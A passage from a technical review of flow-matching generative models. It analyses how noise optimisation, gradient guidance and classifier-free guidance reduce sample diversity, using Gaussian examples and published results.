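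The paper describes the penalty in this experiment in two ways. The main text gives −ln p0(x0), which penalises improbable noise. The appendix gives −ln p(x1), which penalises improbable samples, with p estimated from data by kernel density estimation. The experiment probably used the appendix's version, because the appendix describes the implementation. If so, the collapse cannot be explained by a Gaussian penalty pulling the noise towards zero. With −ln p(x1) and λ = 1, the objective is the negative log-density of the tilted target, up to a constant, and minimising it still moves samples towards the target's peaks instead of drawing them from the target distribution.

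D-Flow failed for a different reason on another pair of distributions, from eight Gaussian clusters to two crescent moons. Its samples got stuck in local minima and stayed there even when it ran longer. Samples stuck in this way can thus keep some variety and still match the target poorly.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer loss of variety in a physical model with three parameters, each uniform between 1 and 3. The cost held two of them near chosen values and ignored the third, so the third should have stayed uniform, and any narrowing of it is excess loss. When the team optimised the noise with the penalty −ln p0(x0), the first two parameters collapsed to single values and the third no longer covered its full range.

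How much such a collapse matters depends on how broad the target is. *D-Flow SGLD* (Parikh, Chen and Wang, 2026) compares D-Flow with a Langevin version on an S-curve and on two moons, using one precise and one imprecise observation. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from a reference posterior.

| Method | S-curve, precise | S-curve, imprecise | Two moons, precise | Two moons, imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
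| D-Flow | 0.189 | 0.449 | 0.056 | 0.251 |
| Langevin version | 0.234 | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.160 |

D-Flow was more accurate than the Langevin version when the target was narrow, since there was little spread to lose. When the target was broad, D-Flow's error was 1.6 to 2.6 times as large as the Langevin version's.

### Penalties on the noise

A penalty on x0 is meant to keep x0 typical of the noise used in training. The simplest is the Gaussian penalty, ‖x0‖²/2. It is lowest at x0 = 0, where the probability density is highest, but typical noise is far from 0. In d dimensions, the squared length of Gaussian noise has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so for the FLUX image model, with d = 65,536, nearly all noise vectors have a length within a few units of 256. In the two-value example, noise of exactly 0 stays at 0 throughout the flow and produces the sample 0, which never occurs in the data.

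An optimiser that minimises the Gaussian penalty pulls the noise towards zero. Parikh and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the noise in typical regions, which is true for a sampler, because random draws from a Gaussian density have typical lengths.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty on the length alone. The length r = ‖x0‖ of Gaussian noise follows the chi distribution, with density proportional to r^(d−1)·e^(−r²/2). The penalty is the negative logarithm of this density:

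R(x0) = ‖x0‖²/2 − (d − 1)·ln‖x0‖ + constant

It is lowest when ‖x0‖² = d − 1. The formula printed in *D-Flow* has the opposite sign, and minimising it would drive ‖x0‖ towards zero or infinity. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) gives the correct version.

The table compares the penalties on the Gaussian example, extended to 1,000 coordinates with a cost that depends only on the first. It shows where the samples end up for λ = 9 after the optimisation converges.

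| Method | First coordinate | Other 999 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted target | Mean 1.8, variance 0.1 | Variance 1 |
| Cost alone | Always 2 | Starting values, variance 1 |
| Cost and Gaussian penalty | Always 1.8 | Always 0 |
| Cost and norm penalty | Always 2 | Starting directions, variance about 0.996 |

The Gaussian penalty does the most harm here, because it removes variety that the cost does not affect. This may also explain why the unconstrained parameter narrowed in the physical model. The norm penalty avoids that harm because it changes only the length of the noise vector, but it does not preserve variety in the first coordinate. If the cost depended on every coordinate, all the samples could end at the same point on the shell of typical noise, and each would still have the lowest possible penalty. Two identical noise vectors have the same total penalty as two unrelated ones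 of the same length.

Wang and colleagues also propose a hard limit, which keeps ‖x0‖² within √(2d) of d. It has the same weakness.

A correct length does not make a single noise vector typical either. Hwang and colleagues started FLUX from noise in a checkerboard pattern and minimised several penalties. After 10,000 iterations with the norm penalty, the checkerboard was still clearly visible in the noise and the image had artefacts. Their own penalty also compares the frequency spectrum of the noise with that of random noise, and it removed the checkerboard. It helps keep each image realistic, but it too applies to one noise vector at a time, so it does not penalise copies of a good vector.

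### The most probable noise and the most probable sample

Even for a single best sample, a penalty on the noise does not measure how probable the sample is. The flow stretches some regions of noise space and compresses others, which changes the density:

−ln p(x1) = −ln p0(x0) + ln|det A|

The Gaussian penalty includes only the first term on the right, so a peak in the noise density is not generally a peak in the data density.

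Suppose, for example, that the data follow a log-normal distribution for which the flow map is x1 = e^(x0). The most probable noise, 0, maps to the sample 1, but the data density is highest at e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) makes the same point about fitting models, and shows that a suitable change of coordinates can make almost any solution the most probable one. The penalties also depend on the choice of coordinate. Wang and colleagues derive theirs from the density of the squared length instead of the length, so their penalty is lowest at ‖x0‖² = d − 2 instead of d − 1, although the noise distribution is the same.

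Wang and colleagues argue that noise from a high-density region of the tilted noise distribution leads to a sample in a high-density region of the tilted target. A region of noise does have the same total probability as the region of samples it produces, but an optimiser increases density, and high-density noise need not produce a high-density sample.

One could add the missing term and penalise −ln p(x1) directly, though this takes more computation. Ben-Hamu and colleagues doubt that it would help with images. When they masked out the centre of an ImageNet photograph, their model assigned the masked version a higher density than the original, at 1.84 bits per dimension compared with 2.02 (lower numbers mean higher density). *MIRA* (2025) raises a further objection to penalties on the noise. It proves that the distance between two noise vectors does not control the KL divergence between the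 image distributions they lead to, and it proposes regularising the image distribution directly.

### When only one answer is wanted

Optimising the noise works well mainly in image restoration, where there is one true image and the tilted target is narrow if the observation is informative. Wang and colleagues compared methods on CelebA, a dataset of faces, by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels. Higher PSNR is better, and an increase of 3 dB halves the squared error.

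| Task | g-covA | g-covG | PnP-Flow | Noise optimisation, Gaussian penalty | Noise optimisation, norm penalty | Noise optimisation, penalty on the gap between ‖x0‖² and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 26.73 | 30.35 | 32.14 | 28.51 | 28.95 | 31.60 |
| Deblurring | 29.72 | 29.50 | 38.74 | 35.12 | 35.23 | 35.27 |
| Super-resolution | 18.45 | 24.18 | 31.33 | 33.30 | 33.32 | 33.31 |
| Random inpainting | 19.61 | 25.49 | 33.87 | 34.02 | 34.01 | 34.03 |
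| Box inpainting | 24.88 | 26.12 | 29.92 | 28.51 | 28.43 | 30.12 |

The first two methods add approximate guidance to the velocity field, and PnP-Flow is designed for restoration. The last version of noise optimisation beats both guidance methods on every task, and beats PnP-Flow on super-resolution and both kinds of inpainting. The choice of penalty hardly matters for deblurring, super-resolution or random inpainting, but it changes the denoising result by about 3 dB.

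PSNR favours methods that return one best guess. A perfect sampler's output and the true image would be independent draws from the same posterior, so their expected squared difference would be twice the posterior variance. The posterior mean has half that error, so it would score about 3 dB higher. In the Gaussian example with λ = 1, the posterior is N(1, 0.5). The expected squared error is 0.5 for the guess 1, which the Gaussian penalty gives, 1.0 for a random posterior sample, and 1.5 for the guess 2, which minimises the cost alone. By this measure, some optimisation is better than sampling, but optimising the cost fully is worse than both.

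In denoising, the observation is the true image plus noise, so the noisy observation itself has the lowest cost, and the flow can reproduce it. Over-optimisation is therefore a risk even when sample diversity does not matter.

Newer results are less favourable to D-Flow. On 100 CelebA test images, Deveney and colleagues report a denoising PSNR of 26.04 for D-Flow and 33.14 for the best methods. The gap was smallest in random inpainting (33.67 against 34.52), where D-Flow had the best LPIPS, meaning its images were perceptually closest to the originals. Optimising the noise is a reasonable way to find one answer from a precise observation, but it is no longer the most accurate.

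### Optimising the noise for a reward

Text-to-image rewards are a harder case, because many different images can fit a prompt. Hwang and colleagues optimised the noise of a one-step FLUX model for 500 iterations to raise a predicted aesthetic score. Without a penalty, the score rose while two quality measures that the search did not use steadily fell. With their penalty on the noise's length and spectrum, all three improved. The experiment shows that a better penalty on the noise can protect image quality, but the researchers did not measure whether different starting points led to different images.

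*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) measured the loss of diversity and found almost no collapse. The method trains a model to improve the starting noise instead of running a new search for every image. After 800 training steps, models trained on three different rewards generated images for 100 new prompts, using eight fixed noise seeds per prompt. The model trained on the aesthetic reward kept 99.2% of the original LPIPS diversity and 99.7% of the diversity in DINO features.

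This result is consistent with the S-curve experiment, because the loss of diversity depends on how far the search goes. In the Gaussian example, five steps leave about a third of the variance and 60 steps leave almost none. A learned adjustment that moves each noise vector only slightly can raise the reward and still leave the eight images distinct. However, pairwise averages can miss the loss of a rare mode, so keeping 99.2% of the LPIPS distance does not mean the images cover 99.2% of the target.

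*It's Never Too Late* (2026) also optimises the starting noise by gradient descent, but does so to increase diversity. It generates a set of images from several noise vectors, scores how different the images are, and backpropagates that score to all the vectors at once. The prompt and the model stay fixed, and a norm penalty keeps the noise typical. Gradient descent on the noise therefore does not necessarily make samples alike; it does so in D-Flow because the cost applies to each sample separately.

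## Adding the cost gradient to the velocity field

A sampler can also draw ordinary starting noise and add the guidance term g to the velocity at every step, which takes a single pass through the flow instead of a search. Samplers usually approximate the exact g with the cost gradient at a predicted endpoint. At high guidance weights, this approximation can pull samples far closer together than they would be in the target distribution.

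### The exact guidance field

On the straight-line path, the base velocity is (x̂1 − x_t)/(1 − t), where x̂1 is the average, under the base model, of the endpoints that a partly generated sample x_t could still reach. The sample therefore always moves towards this average.

The exact guided velocity has the same form, except that each possible endpoint counts in proportion to e^(−λJ). When training pairs noise and data independently, the general formula that Feng and colleagues derive reduces to

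g(x_t, t) = (E[w·x1 | x_t] − x̂1)/(1 − t), with w = e^(−λJ(x1)) / E[e^(−λJ(x1)) | x_t]

The guidance term is thus the reweighted average minus the ordinary one, divided by the remaining time. In the two-value example, both endpoints are equally likely at time 0, so x̂1 = 0. With λ = 1, the reweighted average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and every point starts with an extra velocity of 0.46 towards +1. Over the whole path, guidance moves the boundary between the two modes in the starting noise from 0 to −0.62, and 73% of ordinary Gaussian noise lies above it.

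The average over endpoints is hard to compute because the network gives x̂1 but not the individual endpoints or their probabilities. Feng and colleagues estimate the average by drawing finished samples from the model or the training set and weighting each one by how likely its path is to pass through x_t. They repeat the calculation at every step.

The Monte Carlo method works well in low dimensions. In two-dimensional tests, the Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution kept falling as the number of draws increased from 5 to 10,000. The method also had the best score on seven of nine robot planning tasks.

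In high dimensions, almost no draw is compatible with a given x_t. If the data are a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the logarithms of the weights halfway along the path have a standard deviation of about 50, so one draw usually outweighs all the others combined. The reweighted and ordinary averages are then the same, so the estimated guidance is zero.

This may explain why the Monte Carlo method did poorly on images. On 256×256 faces, it reached a PSNR of only 9 to 10 dB in inpainting, super-resolution and deblurring, compared with 23 to 26 dB for the simplest gradient method. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of the cost, which would require an infeasible number of draws.

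A second network can learn the guidance term in advance, which avoids the sampling. In the planning tasks, however, this method scored on average about 10 points below the best one, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The team blames the instability of training two networks together.

### The gradient at the predicted endpoint

The usual shortcut needs only x̂1, which is the endpoint estimate x_t + (1 − t)·v(x_t, t). If the possible endpoints lie close to x̂1, the denominator of w is approximately e^(−λJ(x̂1)). Expanding the numerator to first order around x̂1 then gives

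w ≈ 1 − λ∇J(x̂1)·(x1 − x̂1)

Substituting this into the exact formula leaves an average of (x1 − x̂1)(x1 − x̂1)ᵀ, which is the endpoint covariance C_t from the previous section. The result is

g ≈ −(λ/(1 − t))·C_t·∇J(x̂1)

As in noise optimisation, the covariance factor lets samples move mainly in directions where the possible endpoints vary, which keeps them close to plausible data.

Calculating C_t directly would take a lot of computation, but with Gaussian starting noise it is proportional to the derivative of x̂1 with respect to x_t. A sampler can therefore include it by backpropagating the cost through the network. Feng and colleagues call this version g^cov-G. Their g^cov-A takes less computation because it replaces the covariance and the time factor with a number the user sets, which avoids backpropagating through the network.

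The team also bounds the error of the first-order approximation. Up to a constant that depends on the velocities, the error is at most

(largest curvature of e^(−λJ)) × (largest eigenvalue of C_t) × (number of dimensions) / e^(−λJ(x̂1))

The first two factors show why the error is small for gentle costs and near the end of the path. The denominator makes the bound tighter when the predicted endpoint has a low cost. At high weights, the bound is too loose to be informative. In the Gaussian example with λ = 9 and a predicted endpoint of 0, dividing by e^(−λJ(x̂1)) multiplies the bound by e^18, or about 66 million.

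The two-value example shows how the approximation fails when the weight λ is large. Suppose the cost falls linearly from 1 at x = −1 to 0 at x = +1. At time 0, the approximate push is λ/2. For λ = 1 this is 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.46. For λ = 9 it is 4.5, while the exact push is just under 1. The approximate push grows in proportion to λ, but the exact push can't exceed 1 because no endpoint lies beyond +1.

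### How much the shortcut narrows a Gaussian

In the Gaussian example, with base distribution N(0, 1) and cost (x − 2)²/2, x_t has variance a_t = t² + (1 − t)². Given x_t, the endpoint is Gaussian with mean and variance

x̂1 = t·x_t/a_t

s_t² = (1 − t)²/a_t

Reweighting this Gaussian by e^(−λJ) moves its mean to (x̂1 + 2λs_t²)/(1 + λs_t²). Subtracting x̂1 and dividing by 1 − t gives the exact guidance:

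g_exact = λs_t²·(2 − x̂1) / ((1 − t)(1 + λs_t²))

The shortcut, with the correct covariance, gives

g_shortcut = λs_t²·(2 − x̂1)/(1 − t)

The shortcut is therefore too strong by a factor of 1 + λs_t². For λ = 9, this factor is 10 at the start, 5.5 halfway and 1.1 at t = 0.9. The error comes from the curvature of the cost, because the slope flattens as the endpoint approaches 2 but the shortcut uses the slope at the current prediction.

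To find the final variance, take two samples a distance D apart and subtract their equations of motion. With the shortcut,

dD/dt = ((2t − 1)/a_t − λt(1 − t)/a_t²)·D

The first term comes from the base flow and integrates to ½ ln a_t, which is 0 at both ends of the path. The second term is −λ/2 times the derivative of t²/a_t. Since t²/a_t rises from 0 to 1, this term integrates to −λ/2 over the path. The distance between the samples is therefore multiplied by e^(−λ/2), and the final variance is e^(−λ).

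Exact guidance divides the second term by 1 + λs_t². Since s_t² = 1 − t²/a_t, we can write r for t²/a_t and integrate over r:

−½ ∫₀¹ λ/(1 + λ(1 − r)) dr = −½ ln(1 + λ)

This gives a final variance of 1/(1 + λ), as it should. The mean under the shortcut follows from the same equation of motion. With q = t/√a_t, it is

2λ ∫₀¹ e^(−λ(1 − q²)/2) dq

| λ | Exact mean | Exact variance | Exact expected cost | Shortcut mean | Shortcut variance | Shortcut expected cost |
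|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 2.36 | 0.0001 | 0.065 |

At λ = 1, the shortcut behaves much like exact guidance with a larger weight. A tilted target with the same expected cost as the shortcut, 0.34, would have λ ≈ 2.3 and a variance of 0.30, so the shortcut's variance of 0.37 is not too small for that cost.

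At λ = 9, the shortcut's expected cost is only 8% lower than with exact guidance, but the variance of its samples is about 800 times smaller. The samples end up beyond the minimum at 2 because the early steps push them too far and the later steps only partly correct this. The KL divergence of the shortcut's distribution from the tilted target is 4.4 nats.

### Tuning a scalar by hand

Practitioners rarely use the shortcut at its nominal strength; they tune its scale and its schedule over time, which reduces the effect considerably. Suppose g = −c·∇J(x̂1) in the Gaussian example, with c constant over time. The same calculation gives a final variance of e^(−πc/2), so c = 1.47 produces the correct variance of 0.1 for λ = 9. The mean is then 1.86, close to the exact 1.80. This works because exact guidance multiplies the gradient by between 0.9 and 1.9 for the first nine tenths of the path, so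 1.47 stays fairly close to the exact multiplier until the end.

We could choose this constant only because we knew the target variance, and one scalar rarely suits every direction. For example, we can add a second, independent coordinate with a base standard deviation of 0.1 and the same quadratic cost around 2. The table shows the results for λ = 9.

| Guidance | Broad coordinate | Narrow coordinate |
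|---|---|---|
| Exact | Mean 1.80, variance 0.10 | Mean 0.17, variance 0.0092 |
| Shortcut with covariance | Mean 2.36, variance 0.0001 | Mean 0.17, variance 0.0091 |
| Shortcut with constant c = 1.47 | Mean 1.86, variance 0.10 | Mean 0.79, variance 0.0068 |

With the covariance factor, guidance is almost exact in the narrow coordinate but removes the variety in the broad one. The tuned constant preserves variety in the broad coordinate but pushes the narrow one nearly eight base standard deviations from its mean, where the base model has almost no data. Replacing the covariance with a scalar can therefore avoid the loss of diversity but produce implausible samples.

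The experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that the covariance usually helps. In the planning tasks, g^cov-G scored 8 points more than g^cov-A on average, and it had a higher PSNR in all three image restoration tasks. Neither score measures diversity, but in their two-dimensional plots the gradient methods concentrated samples on some points, while the Monte Carlo and learned versions nearly matched the correct distribution. The starting noise in those tests was not Gaussian, so the conditions under which the g^cov-G formula is derived did not hold.

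Wang and colleagues found that g^cov-A did not collapse in the physical model with three parameters. It kept the full range of the parameter that the cost ignored, whereas optimising the noise had narrowed that range. However, the other two parameters too often fell outside the range that the target allows, and sometimes outside the training data. The generated trajectories also agreed less well with their own parameters than those from the methods that changed the starting noise. In the fluid-flow task, g^cov-A reached the lowest guidance cost of any method, but its solutions were hardly more valid than unguided ones.

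In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) steered a text-to-image diffusion model with the gradient of the PickScore reward. Weak guidance left the images almost unchanged, and strong guidance produced visible artefacts. They note that the predicted-endpoint approximation is biased, but attribute the artefacts to the reward gradient itself, which can act like an adversarial perturbation of the image. A better approximation to the guidance field would not remove that problem. Classifier-free guidance avoids the reward gradient by extrapolating between two learned velocities.

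### Handwritten digits with uniform strokes

Wang and colleagues compared gradient guidance with sampling of the starting noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The cost was the negative log-probability that a classifier assigned to the requested digit, multiplied by 1,000. Gradient guidance used g^cov-A with a constant scalar. The sampling method left the velocity field unchanged and drew the starting noise with an unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which adds random noise to each gradient step. A second classifier judged whether each generated image showed the requested digit.

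| Method | Label accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance, g^cov-A | 98.5% | 57.1 |
| Langevin sampling of the noise | 87.6% | 46.7 |

Gradient guidance almost always produced the right digit, but the digits looked alike, with uniformly thick strokes. The sampled noise gave more wrong digits but a better (lower) FID. The team attributes the FID difference to variety, arguing that the covariance of the g^cov-A images is further from that of real digits.

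The published images support this reading, but the FID alone does not establish it. Digits with unusually thick strokes would differ from real ones in both the mean and the covariance of their features, and the team reports only the total FID, which combines the two differences. They also computed it from only 400 images. If they used the standard 2,048 image features, the estimated covariance matrix has a rank of at most 399, so it has zero variance in most directions of the feature space.

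The reference images for each label were real examples of that digit, so wrong digits should raise the FID. The Langevin method still had the lower FID, even though about one in eight of its images showed the wrong digit. This makes it more likely that the g^cov-A images were a poorer match for the natural range of handwriting.

The FID still cannot distinguish the intended narrowing from excess loss of diversity, because it compares samples with real digits, not with the tilted target. Multiplying the cost by 1,000 raises the classifier's probability to the power of 1,000. An image with a 99% probability of being a five then has only 0.004% of the weight of one with a probability of 100%. If thick strokes raise the classifier's probability, the target favours thick strokes, and even an exact sampler would produce less varied digits.

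At this weight, the target should also contain almost no digits that the guiding classifier assigns to the wrong class. The 12% error rate in the Langevin samples suggests either that the sampler had not reached its target within its 150-step limit, or that the guiding classifier misclassified some images. In the first case, part of the extra variety comes from weaker guidance. A fairer test would vary the strength of both methods and compare their diversity at equal label accuracy, but Wang and colleagues report only one setting for each.

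### Damping the gradient

The Gaussian calculation suggests dividing the shortcut by 1 + λs_t². This damps the guidance early, when the endpoint is uncertain, and leaves it nearly unchanged at the end. The correction is exact only for this example, because it relies on a Gaussian endpoint distribution and a quadratic cost.

Gao, Li and Li (2026), in *Terminally constrained flow-based generative models from an optimal control perspective*, develop a more general form of damping, called TOCFlow. They want finished samples to satisfy an equation h(x) = 0, so they use the cost H = ½‖h‖². They look for the push that minimises the expected final cost plus a penalty on the squared size of the push over the whole path. Finding the exact optimum is impractical for large models, so TOCFlow multiplies the ordinary gradient by

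τ = ‖h‖² / (‖h‖² + s·‖∇H‖²)

Here h and H refer to the endpoint that the base flow would reach from x_t, and the gradient is with respect to x_t. s is the integral of the inverse penalty over the remaining time. The damping is strongest when a lot of guidance remains and the cost responds strongly to a push. The damping requires no extra gradient, so TOCFlow takes about as much compute as ordinary gradient guidance.

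Gao and colleagues derive the final spread for a Gaussian base distribution and the cost x²/2, using a number γ to summarise the total strength of the guidance. Ordinary gradient guidance multiplies the standard deviation by e^(−γ), whereas the optimal push multiplies it by 1/(1 + γ). They call the difference over-compression. The table applies their formulas to a base standard deviation of 1, with a constant penalty on the push.

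| Penalty on the push | Ordinary gradient | TOCFlow | Optimal push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.075 | 0.060 |

TOCFlow removes nearly all of the over-compression relative to the optimal push, but the optimal push does not produce the tilted target. Its objective penalises how far guidance moves each sample, instead of the KL divergence from the base distribution, so it contains no entropy term. The optimal push multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by 1/(1 + γ). The tilted target with λ = γ has the same mean, but its variance is 1/(1 + γ) instead of 1/(1 + γ)². Noise optimisation stopped at the correct mean has the same variance shortfall.

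## Classifier-free guidance at high weights

Classifier-free guidance is the standard way to make a sampler follow a condition c, such as a text prompt or a class label. It needs no reward model, because its cost is implicit in the conditional and unconditional velocities that the network has learned. At high weights, it still makes samples more alike.

### The implicit cost

During training, the network receives the condition for some examples and an empty condition for the rest. It therefore learns both a conditional velocity v(x|c) and an unconditional velocity v(x). The sampler combines them with a weight γ:

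γ·v(x|c) + (1 − γ)·v(x)

A weight of 1 gives the plain conditional model. Higher weights extrapolate past the conditional velocity, away from the unconditional one. Some papers define the weight as γ − 1, but every weight below is γ.

Because the two coefficients sum to one, the same combination applies to the scores. By Bayes' rule, the guided score is then

∇log p_t(x) + γ·∇log p_t(c|x)

At time 1, this is the score of a density proportional to p(x)·p(c|x)^γ. That density is the tilted target for the unconditional distribution, with cost J(x) = −log p(c|x) and λ = γ. The cost is low for samples that clearly belong to c. At γ = 1 the target is p(x|c), which is the distribution to preserve in most studies of this method. If we take p(x|c) as the base distribution instead, the weight on the cost is γ − 1.

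### Why the sampler misses the tilted target

At each time t, the guided score is the score of the product p_t(x|c)^γ·p_t(x)^(1−γ), where both factors are distributions of noised samples. Tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise gives a different distribution. The guided flow therefore uses the correct score for the product at each time, but it does not transport the product at one time to the product at the next.

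Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the distribution that deterministic guidance produces instead. For the straight-line path, their formula becomes

q(x) ∝ p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) · exp(−γ(γ − 1)·∫₀¹ (t/(1 − t))·‖v(x_t|c) − v(x_t)‖² dt)

Here x_t is the guided path that ends at x. The last factor lowers the probability of samples whose paths cross regions where the two velocities differ greatly.

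The Gaussian example from earlier sections shows how much this matters. Let the unconditional distribution be N(0, 1) and the conditional one N(1, 0.5), which makes the implicit cost (x − 2)²/2 plus a constant. The conditional flow alone multiplies the distance between two samples by √0.5, and the unconditional flow leaves it unchanged. Guidance applies the first contraction γ times over, so the final variance is 2^(−γ), whereas the tilted target has variance 1/(1 + γ). The final mean is

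γ·2^((1−γ)/2) · ∫₀¹ (1 + q²)^((γ−1)/2) dq

The last column of the table shows a stochastic sampler, which adds noise at every step. The values in that column come from formulas in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026).

| γ | Tilted target | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean 1.00, variance 0.50 | Mean 1.00, variance 0.50 | Mean 1.00, variance 0.50 |
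| 3 | Mean 1.50, variance 0.25 | Mean 2.00, variance 0.125 | Mean 1.75, variance 0.19 |
| 9 | Mean 1.80, variance 0.10 | Mean 2.37, variance 0.002 | Mean 2.00, variance 0.059 |

At γ = 9, the deterministic sampler and the tilted target both have an expected cost of 0.070, but the sampler's variance is about 50 times smaller. The extra narrowing doesn't lower the expected cost because the samples overshoot the cost's minimum at 2.

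Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove the same contrast in a Gaussian construction, where the variance falls as 2^(−γ) with a deterministic sampler but only roughly as 1/γ with a stochastic one. They also prove that in some cases neither sampler produces the tilted target.

### Three stages of the loss

A single Gaussian cannot show what happens to separate modes, so *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) models the conditional distribution as a mixture of narrow Gaussians and the unconditional one as a standard Gaussian. The paper divides sampling into three stages.

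In the early stage, the sample is mostly noise, and the conditional velocity points towards the average of all the modes, μ̄. The unconditional average is 0, so at time 0 the guided velocity is γμ̄ − x. Every sample therefore starts moving towards γμ̄, which is γ times as far from the origin as the true average. Jin and colleagues prove that, early on, guided samples are closer to γμ̄ on average than unguided ones.

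In the middle stage, samples separate into modes. For two modes of unequal weight, the paper proves that samples in some region of space always end up in the weaker mode, and that this region does not depend on γ. Guidance at this stage only moves samples faster towards the mode they were already approaching. The weaker mode loses samples because the early shift leaves few of them in its region. If μ̄ is closer to the stronger mode, all samples near a magnified copy of μ̄ end up in that mode, and this neighbourhood grows with the magnification.

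In the late stage, each sample is near one mode, and guidance strengthens the pull towards that mode's centre. Two samples in the same mode end up closer together than they would without guidance, which is the contraction described in the Gaussian example.

The theory predicts that strong early guidance removes whole kinds of image, while strong late guidance removes variation in detail. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", Jin and colleagues found that strong early guidance and a constant high weight both gave mostly large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and palettes. To test the late stage, they ran the sampler partway from one noise vector, added small random perturbations and continued at either a low or a high weight. For a prompt about a futuristic city, the mean squared difference between the images was 0.0103 at the low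 weight and 0.0025 at the high one. The published comparisons illustrate both predictions but cover only one prompt each, so they do not show how large the effects are in general.

### A formula for the guided density

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact density for a similar model. Their time runs from data at 0 to noise at 1, which is reversed here. They model the unconditional distribution as a single broad Gaussian with mean μ̄ and covariance Σ, because real unconditional models produce much poorer samples than conditional ones, which suggests that unconditional models capture less structure. The conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same covariance, whose centres μ_k are all equally far from μ̄ when measured in units of Σ.

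In this model, the guided velocity equals the ordinary velocity for a magnified mixture, with centres μ̄ + γ(μ_k − μ̄) and covariance γΣ. The sampler would produce exactly that mixture if its starting noise had covariance γΣ. The actual starting noise has covariance Σ, so it contains too few distant points. The finished density is therefore the magnified mixture multiplied by

W(x) = γ^(n/2)·exp(−((γ − 1)/(2γ))·‖x0‖²)

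where n is the number of dimensions, x0 is the starting noise that leads to x, and the length of x0 is also in units of Σ. This factor is largest for the sample that grows from zero noise. Guidance thus has two effects. It magnifies the features that distinguish each component, and it shifts probability towards the zero-noise sample.

In the team's one-dimensional example, the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1), and the conditional distribution has two equally likely modes, at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. A noise value of 0 stays at 0, midway between the modes, so the second effect pulls both modes inwards. The table gives approximate values, calculated from the formula, for samples that end up above 0.

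| γ | Centre of magnified component | Mean of samples | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 9 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 10 | 30 | 26.8 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 20 | 60 | 54.5 | 2.6 | 5% |

The variance of all samples, positive and negative together, rises from 10 to almost 3,000, but each group becomes much tighter relative to the distance between the modes. Raw variance can therefore grow while samples become more similar in kind.

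Some measures of diversity are misleading at high weights. In ten-evaluation tests by Jin and colleagues, raising the constant weight from 3 to 9 changed a diversity score little, from 1.07 to 1.11 and back to 1.08, while colour saturation rose from 0.28 to 0.57. Exaggerated features may have kept the diversity score up even as the content of the images became more uniform.

The example does not reproduce the late-stage contraction. The tilted target has modes at ±3γ, each with variance 1, so the guided samples spread more within each mode than the target does. The implicit cost does not narrow the components because they all have the same covariance as the unconditional distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, because one would expect the unconditional distribution to be broader.

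### What happens to a rarer mode

The same one-dimensional model also gives the rate at which a weaker mode disappears. Suppose the mode at −3 has a share π = 0.3 and the mode at +3 has 0.7. The flow preserves the order of the samples, and in the magnified mixture the lowest 30% belong to the weaker mode. With ordinary starting noise, that mode's share is therefore approximately

Φ(√γ·Φ⁻¹(π))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

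| γ | Weaker mode, guided sampler | Weaker mode, tilted target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1% | Below 0.001% |

The tilted target loses the weaker mode faster than the sampler does, so a more exact sampler would make the loss worse. The unconditional Gaussian gives both modes the same density, so the less probable conditional mode has a lower p(c|x) and hence a higher implicit cost, by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Guidance in effect penalises a kind of image for being less common under the prompt, which is rarely what a user wants.

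Here the zero-noise sample lies in the stronger mode, so the formula by Pfrommer and colleagues and the early shift that Jin and colleagues describe favour the same mode.

### The test on FLUX

Pfrommer and colleagues tested this prediction on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a text-to-image flow model. They chose prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. From 54 candidates, they kept 29 for which both outcomes were reasonably common at γ = 1. For each prompt, they generated images from 512 starting noises, using the same noises at weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12. A vision-language model labelled the outcomes.

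Using exactly zero noise often gave images with severe artefacts, so the team looked for the favoured outcome by removing the coarse spatial structure from ordinary noise and keeping the fine detail. They made a prediction only if all eight images generated this way showed the same outcome.

For prompts that split almost evenly at γ = 1, the share of images with the predicted outcome grew with the weight, but the other outcome did not disappear. The main plot covers only prompts where the predicted outcome started below 60%, and of those it shows the five with the largest increases. It therefore shows that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is for a typical prompt.

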